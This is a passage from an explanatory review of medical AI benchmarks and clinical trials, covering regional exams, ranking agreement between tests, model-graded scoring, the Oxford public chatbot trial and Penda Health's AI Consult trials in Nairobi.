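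Item response theory, the method used to score ENAMED, can place questions from several exams on one difficulty scale, but only if the exams share questions or candidates. Using the language models as the shared candidates would be circular because the method assumes that a candidate has the same ability on both exams. If every model knew too little African medicine, the method would rate the African questions as more difficult instead of revealing the gap. ENAMED comes closest to a fair comparison because about 89,000 people took the same exam as the models, but it compares the models only with Brazilian candidates and doesn't connect their results to other benchmarks.

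### The weak spots side by side

Comparing fields within one benchmark avoids some of these problems, because the scoring rule and language stay the same. The AfriMed-QA column summarises 30 models from 2024 or earlier, and the HealthQA-BR column gives GPT-4.1's scores. D'addario reports that the other models also performed unevenly but doesn't break down their results in the same detail.

| Weak spot | AfriMed-QA | HealthQA-BR | Evidence from other tests | Likeliest explanation |
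|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics | Among the weaker fields | 79.4% | GPT-4o got all 23 questions right on Portugal's exam | Local content or harder questions |
| Pathology | Among the weaker fields | 97.6% | — | Feature of the African test |
| Surgical fields | Among the weaker fields | Orthopaedics 68.4%, neurosurgery 60.0% | — | Possibly a general knowledge gap |
| Infectious disease | Among the weaker fields | — | Models diagnosed tropical diseases at least as well as others in Brazilian case reports | Feature of the test, or local treatment |
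| Public health | No separate category | 80.8% | UK public health guidance was the easiest test in Medmarks | Gap in local knowledge |
| Social work | Not tested | 68.4% | — | Possibly a gap in local knowledge |
| Context and completeness | Multiple choice can't show it | Multiple choice can't show it | GPT-4.1 scored 38.1 and 39.3 on HealthBench | Behaviour and scoring |
| Calculation and coding | — | — | Weak in both Medmarks and MedHELM | Gap in skill |

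Paediatrics is the most likely weakness shared by both exams, although GPT-4o's perfect score in Portugal suggests that the cause is local content or harder questions. The African evidence is weaker than it first appears. Nigeria supplied 286 of the 585 expert paediatrics questions, and its questions were harder for models in general. The clinicians recruited by Olatunji and colleagues also saw potential harm in only 2 of 274 rated answers on paediatrics, though these raters were lenient.

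The evidence for a knowledge gap is much weaker in pathology. A tumour looks the same under a microscope in any country, and GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes on the Brazilian pathology questions. Nigerian professors supplied 243 of AfriMed-QA's 293 expert pathology questions. AfriMed-QA let each contributor write up to 300 questions, so one person could have written all 243, and that person's difficult wording or wrong answers could make the whole field look weak. Clinicians rated the models' pathology answers 4.73 out of 5 on average for correctness, higher than their answers in internal medicine and paediatrics. GPT-4.1 is also newer than the models in the African study, so some of the difference may come from general improvement in models.

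**Surgery** results agree more closely across the two studies. In the African study, clinicians saw potential harm in 8 of 144 surgery answers, or 5.6 percent, the highest rate of any specialty. Neurosurgery had the lowest correctness rating (4.44) and was also GPT-4.1's worst field in the Brazilian study. The samples are small, with 48 ratings in one study and 25 questions in the other, but the studies used different questions and ways of judging answers. Surgical decisions often depend on scans and on what the surgeon finds during an operation, which may be one reason models learn them less well from text.

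**Public health and social work** appear as weaknesses mainly because HealthQA-BR tests them. Exams for doctors contain little social work, so a model could know almost nothing about it and still score well on MedQA. Public health in general doesn't seem hard for models. They averaged 83 percent on PubHealthBench, the easiest test in *Medmarks*, although its questions have seven options. The UK Health Security Agency and its partners used a language model to write the questions from 687 British government documents. These may be easier than an exam board's questions, but the high score also suggests that models have learned British public health advice from the web. A gap in knowledge of Brazil's health system is therefore more plausible than one in public health generally. Social work has no similar test from another country, so the cause of its low scores is unclear.

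**Context and completeness** failures don't show up in exam questions, which supply the relevant facts and ask for one option. HealthBench can reveal whether a model fails to ask for a missing fact or leaves out a warning, though some of the apparent weakness in completeness comes from scoring that rewards longer replies.

Models are weak at **calculation and coding**, which the four main benchmarks barely test. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can work out 55 kinds of clinical score or measurement from a patient's notes, such as a due date or a risk of bleeding. Models averaged 44 percent on it in *Medmarks*. In MedHELM they also did badly on this test, on choosing billing codes and on writing database queries. When *Medmarks* gave some models a calculator and a programming tool, several improved greatly, but others did worse, often because they never used the tools or still reached a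 wrong answer with them. Gemini 3 Pro rejected a correct result from its tool 13 times.

Language does not seem to explain the weak scores in any field. AfriMed-QA is in English, and GPT-4.1's near-perfect results in Portuguese pathology and ophthalmology show that it can read medical Portuguese. Language gaps are clearest in tests that translate the same questions into languages such as Zulu and Wolof.

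### Do different tests rank models in the same order?

A benchmark may rank models well even if its scores are hard to interpret. Olatunji and colleagues ran 29 models on both MedQA and AfriMed-QA, and the two tests rank them almost identically. Of the 406 pairs of models, 385 have the same order on both tests, 19 swap places and 2 are tied, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Eight of the 19 swaps involve OpenBioLLM 70B, whose MedQA score is probably too low because of how the researchers ran it.

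The models' rankings on MedQA and AfriMed-QA agree partly because their MedQA scores varied so widely, from 33 to 88 percent. But the agreement is also evidence against large differences between these models in how much African medicine they know. A model with unusually good African knowledge should have ranked much higher on AfriMed-QA than on MedQA, and only OpenBioLLM 70B did.

Rankings change much more between exam questions and open-ended tasks. *Medmarks* divides its 30 benchmarks into 19 with answers that a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions and calculations, and 11 open-ended ones, such as HealthBench and writing clinical notes, which mostly need model graders. To combine tests with different scales, the researchers use a win rate. For each benchmark, they calculate the share of other models that a model beats, counting a tie as half a win. They then average these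 shares over the benchmarks:

win rate = Σ log(*N*)·*W* ÷ Σ log(*N*)

Here *W* is the model's share of wins on a benchmark and *N* is the number of questions in it. The logarithm stops large benchmarks from dominating. One with 11,076 questions counts about twice as much as one with 100, instead of 110 times as much.

The table lists win rates (in percent) and ranks for the 12 models that the researchers ran on both groups.

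| Model | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 (1st) | 47.1 (8th) |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0 (2nd) | 62.4 (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6 (3rd) | 50.0 (6th) |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.4 (4th) | 63.9 (1st) |
| GLM 4.7 | 62.0 (5th) | 45.2 (9th) |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.3 (6th) | 51.6 (5th) |
| Baichuan M3 | 59.8 (7th) | 56.8 (3rd) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.7 (8th) | 55.1 (4th) |
| Qwen3 30B | 55.9 (9th) | 41.3 (11th) |
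| Baichuan M2 | 55.2 (10th) | 47.6 (7th) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.6 (11th) | 42.7 (10th) |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.2 (12th) | 36.3 (12th) |

Of the 66 pairs of models, 46 keep their order, so Kendall's tau is 0.39. Gemini 3 Pro accounts for 7 of the 20 swaps, and without it tau would be 0.53. By comparison, tau was 0.82 between the translated and localised versions of the Japanese HealthBench. Changing the type of task therefore seems to reorder models more than changing the country does. However, the two studies used different models, and the 12 in Medmarks are closer in ability than the 29 in the African study.

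The choice of graders may explain some of the reordering. OpenAI's models took the top two places on the open-ended tests, where OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini was the main grader and the only one for HealthBench. It could have favored answers in the style of other OpenAI models. That wouldn't explain Gemini's fall, since a Google model was the second grader on many of the tests. The NYU study of clinical tools found the same split between a newer Gemini model and GPT, so a real difference between the models is more likely than a peculiarity of one set of tests.

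MedHELM tests fewer models on tasks closer to hospital work. It is designed around 121 tasks, from suggesting diagnoses to scheduling, that 29 clinicians helped to define. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe an early version with 35 benchmarks. The published version has 37, of which 14 use private data, and compares nine models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
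| DeepSeek R1 | 66% | 0.75 |
| o3-mini | 66% | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 0.68 |

The win rates exaggerate the gaps between the models. o3-mini won nearly three times as many comparisons as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its average score was only 9 points higher on a 100-point scale. A model that is slightly better on nearly every test gets a high win rate. Win rates are therefore useful for ranking models but a poor measure of how much a hospital would gain by switching.

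The published study also compares its ranking with general-purpose leaderboards. GPT-4o fell from the 80th percentile to the 56th, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from the 86th to the 44th. The researchers conclude that general benchmarks can't reliably predict performance on medical tasks. But with nine models, one place equals about 11 percentile points, so GPT-4o fell only about two places. The more useful finding is that several leading models did similarly well on MedQA and other question sets but differed more on tasks such as writing clinical notes.

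MedHELM's scores for different kinds of work can't be compared directly either. Models scored between 0.74 and 0.85 on clinical notes and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration. A jury of three models graded the notes on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and gave nearly full marks for clarity (4.7 to 5.0 out of 5). Most administrative tasks had one exact right answer, so some of the difference comes from the more forgiving scoring of the notes.

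The jury's grades agreed with clinicians' grades about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.43. Bedi and colleagues based this comparison on only 56 replies, so the 95 percent interval for the jury's correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury's three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, were also among the nine models being ranked. Other combinations of three judges gave similar results, with the same best and worst models on 12 of the 13 open-ended benchmarks, but this doesn't rule out a bias that the judges share.

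Studies also disagree about whether medical training helps. Olatunji and colleagues found that medical models mostly did worse than general models of the same size, while *Medmarks* found the opposite for most newer medical models. MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 50.2 percent on the checkable tests, compared with 46.1 percent for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it builds on. Baichuan M3 was about level with its base model, Qwen3 235B, on those tests but 5 points ahead on the open-ended ones. Better models and fairer scoring probably both contributed to the different results, since *Medmarks* left out older medical models as outdated and its scoring program is more tolerant of badly formatted answers. A medical system can beat its base model and still be worse than the leading general models, which beat both specialised clinical tools in the NYU study.

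## Do benchmark scores predict performance in care?

A good score helps a patient only if the model gives good advice in practice, someone acts on the advice, and acting on it improves the patient's health. Comparisons with clinicians on written cases mostly test the advice. Studies with members of the public test whether people can use it, and trials in clinics can measure its effects on patients' health.

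### Kenyan and Rwandan clinicians on written cases

Mwaniki and colleagues compared five models (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and MedGemma) with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases drawn at random from 5,107 local scenarios. Panels of physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 in 11 domains without knowing who or what had written it. The models' average ratings were higher than the clinicians' in nine domains and about equal in the other two.

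| Domain (higher is better) | Clinicians | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Few omissions of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

Clinicians did worst on omissions, as they did in the AfriMed-QA ratings, and part of the gap is again due to their shorter answers. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the raters also judged the clinicians' answers more likely to cause harm.

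For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, 101 community health workers in Rwanda recorded questions in Kinyarwanda over three weeks about the kinds of patients they see. Evaluators compared answers from five models with answers from Rwandan general practitioners and nurses on 506 of the questions. In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 out of 5, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B 3.99. All five scored higher than the clinicians, and Gemini averaged 0.83 points more than the general practitioners. When the researchers asked questions in Kinyarwanda, Meditron's replies were unusable and the other four models lost only 0.15 points.

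Exam scores would have predicted the overall result fairly well but would have been a poor basis for choosing a model. DeepSeek R1 slightly outscored GPT-4o on MedQA but did clearly worse on the health workers' questions.

The Rwandan researchers had also trained the health workers to describe each case fully. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings because they didn't follow the required structure, were inaudible or lacked information that a clinician needs. This made the comparison fair to everyone answering, but it removed the cases in which a good adviser would need to ask a question first. The researchers acknowledge that one question and one answer don't capture daily practice, and that health workers might not follow the advice.

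### General models against clinical tools

In the NYU study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate both on the benchmarks and on 100 questions from physicians, so the benchmarks correctly predicted which group of systems physicians would prefer. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, three physicians from a group of 12 rated each reply blind for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety.

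The two companies rejected the result. OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper, saying in part that the NYU researchers had earlier sought access to its software to build a competing product and been refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, says they disclosed their interests as the journal required and stand by the study. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others couldn't reproduce the study. The researchers published their rating criteria and some example questions, but not all 100.

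A later preprint found the opposite, with OpenEvidence ahead of the general models. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the study's data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither study is a good basis for choosing a tool until a group without ties to either side repeats the comparison on public questions.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that physicians' ratings favour the general models because those models write more fluently. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for second opinions on difficult cases. A single ranking can't show which tool is better for each task.

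Blind ratings also don't measure how physicians respond when a tool is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with a model's help. They weren't told that the model's answer or its citations were wrong on some of the questions. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also accepted some of the wrong answers. The model was right on 86 percent of the pool that supplied most of the questions. At that score, about one answer in seven is wrong, and the harm depends on how many of those a physician catches.

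### Members of the public using a chatbot

Andrew Bean and his colleagues at Oxford tested whether chatbots help people without medical training. They published the trial in *Nature Medicine* as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Doctors developed ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models or their usual sources, such as a search engine. Participants then named the likely condition and chose what to do next.

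The table combines Scimex's figures with the results for each model and the control group that The Decoder reports.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | No worse than with a model |

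The models' own scores on naming conditions would have predicted a large benefit to users, but there was none. On choosing what action to take, the models averaged only 56 percent when given the whole scenario, and people using them scored about 12 points lower. Much of the failure on this task therefore came from the models, and a test that asked when to seek care as well as what the illness was would have revealed it in advance.

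The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information and that the model sometimes misled them. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that slight differences in wording changed the model's answers, and that people struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, says "Medicine is messy" in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), and had suspected that clean exam questions were a poor substitute for patients.

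The trial has limits. The participants weren't ill, so they couldn't notice a symptom that the scenario didn't mention, and they had less reason to persist than someone in pain. The three models date from 2024. Newer ones might ask better questions, but the trial can't show whether that would be enough.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes the result to benchmark cases that already supply the relevant facts, which a doctor would have to find. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

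If people leave out important facts, a chatbot that asks follow-up questions should do better. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms. The Google researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a system built on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the four interviewing versions were about 28 percent more accurate on average than the user-led one. Versions that asked the standard questions taught in medical training included the reported diagnosis in their top five suggestions in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 72.1 percent for versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

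This supports the idea that missing information was part of the problem in the Oxford trial, but it isn't a replication, because Breda and colleagues scored the list the system produced, while the Oxford researchers scored what the person concluded after reading the replies. A chatbot can include the right diagnosis in a list of five and still leave the user believing one of the other four. Only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis, and the researchers relied on these self-reports.

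The system's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. These clinicians couldn't ask questions themselves, so the result doesn't show that the system would be more accurate than a doctor who can talk to the patient.

### Does a chatbot send emergencies to hospital?

A benchmark can also make a product look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine. For each case, the product had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department. It recommended too little urgency in 51.6 percent of emergencies. OpenAI's recent models score very highly on HealthBench Consensus, which includes emergency advice, so the two tests seem to contradict each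 other.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) traces the figure to 33 of 64 answers. All 64 come from four cases: two versions each of a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The original researchers produced 16 variants of each case by changing details such as the patient's race and sex. Answers about two illnesses are weak evidence about emergencies in general, even if every answer is accurate.

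The replication then kept the medical facts fixed but changed the wording of the question and the answer format. In one condition, a patient described the facts in ordinary language and asked whether and how soon they needed to be seen. The measured failure rate depended on these changes. A forced choice between four letters may therefore overstate how often the product would fail users in conversation, but this doesn't show that the product is safe.

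In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a newer triage benchmark, strong models recommended unnecessary care, missed needed care and changed their advice when the researchers altered irrelevant details of the patient's message. The paper warns that even a high score on its benchmark wouldn't establish that a model is ready for use.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The strongest evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, has GPT-4o check their notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one comes with optional advice, and a red one interrupts the clinician, who must read the advice but need not follow it.

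*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Physicians who didn't know about the tool reviewed notes from 5,666 of the visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers.

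The paper also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one treatment error per 13.9. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. Yet only 4.3 percent of patients whose clinician didn't have the tool said in a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8 percent of patients whose clinician did, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many illnesses in primary care get better despite a poor treatment plan, so a tool can prevent many errors without visibly changing how patients feel a week later.

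Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* urged caution about the headline figures. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, later reported a larger test of patients' health. This randomised trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

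The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with the tool to the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
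| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | — | — | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | — | — | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

The tool improved the notes, but the trial didn't show that it reduced treatment failure. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23 percent decrease in failures that wasn't statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, whereas the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, across which the two groups were spread unevenly. For example, one clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent of the others. If that clinic's patients tend to do worse regardless of the tool, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

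GPT-4o's scores would have predicted that its advice in the clinics would be mostly good, but no test of the model alone could have predicted how often clinicians would set good advice aside. The model had done well on medical exams and on the Rwandan health workers' questions. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians fully followed only 20 percent of these alerts, partly followed 57 percent and ignored 23 percent. The panel thought the clinician's response unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

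Patients with a fever received antibiotics almost as often with the tool (76 percent) as without it (79 percent). Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

### Why the trial couldn't settle the question

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was raised. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A benefit like this matters a great deal to one family, but it is too rare to change an average much.

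The usual formula for the number of patients that each group in a trial needs is

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the outcome rates in the two groups, and the factor 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold for significance. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0 to 1.5 percent takes about 10,800 patients in each group. Because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, Agweyu and colleagues planned for 1.5 times as many, which gives about 32,000 across both groups. Detecting a fall in deaths and admissions from 0.4 to 0.3 percent takes about 109,000 across both groups without that increase.

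The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 percent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The results make a large benefit unlikely but are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so there was less to improve than in many public clinics. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could exchange advice. Two researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical help but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

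Agweyu and colleagues also cite trials of other uses. These include randomised trials of two chatbots, one for referrals to specialists and one designed with a local community, and a small Japanese trial in which a model's drafts improved clinical notes. The improvement in notes matches the Kenyan result, but it doesn't show that patients' health improved.

### Regional benchmarks or trials?

One argument for better regional benchmarks is that existing ones can miss common local health concerns. About a fifth of the Rwandan health workers' questions concerned malaria, compared with 0.2 percent of the questions in six public consumer benchmarks. The Rwandan researchers argue that the shortage of local test sets makes it harder to find a model's faults before anyone uses it on patients. Benchmarks are also cheap and quick to run. Generating one model's answers to all 507 Kenyan cases cost less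 than nine dollars, so researchers can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out, while trials are too slow for that.

Benchmarks can also test dangers too rare to study in a trial. Six people died during the Penda trial, far too few to show how the tool handles meningitis. A benchmark can include enough meningitis cases, with the drugs and referral options of a Kenyan clinic. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, want such tests to examine a system's reasoning, the safety of its steps and its use of resources as well as its final answer.

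The argument for trials is that models that answer well on paper have repeatedly failed to produce the expected benefit. Mahdi compares chatbots with new drugs, which need clinical trials before sale. Ghassemi says there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Penda could not have learned when to show its alerts from even a good regional benchmark. It first planned to check a visit when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change course. Penda also chose GPT-4o partly because it answered fast enough to be useful, although slower reasoning models handled difficult health questions better.

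Clinicians' use of the tool changed even though the model stayed the same. In the first month of the earlier study, those who could see the red alerts resolved only slightly more of the problems than those who couldn't. The number of unresolved alerts fell substantially after Penda coached the clinicians, appointed colleagues as champions and showed each of them how they compared with others. The later trial added no such incentives, which may be one reason clinicians followed so few alerts in full.

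The disagreement depends largely on whether models fail because of gaps in their knowledge or because of how people use them. In the Oxford and Penda trials, use was the larger problem. But Penda's instructions to the model included a summary of Kenyan guidelines, so the tool didn't have to rely on what it learned in training. A tool without that help, or one that has to work in Wolof, could fail for lack of knowledge, and a regional benchmark would show this before any patient was at risk. Relevant benchmarks are therefore useful for rejecting models that score poorly, but models that score well still need to be tested with people.

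Penda has already used a cheaper method that falls between the two. AI Consult ran in the background for clinicians without access to it and recorded the alerts it would have shown them. This tests a model on the incomplete notes of real visits without affecting anyone's care, and a clinic can repeat it with each new model. It can't show whether clinicians would follow the advice, but a trial or a smaller user study can.

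Expert review becomes expensive once a tool is in use. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, having experts review the answers would cost more than 13 million dollars a year, even at a tenth of what the Rwandan researchers paid their evaluators. The researchers therefore call for automatic grading to monitor tools after launch. Someone would have to check such a grader against local doctors, as was done for HealthBench and its Japanese version.
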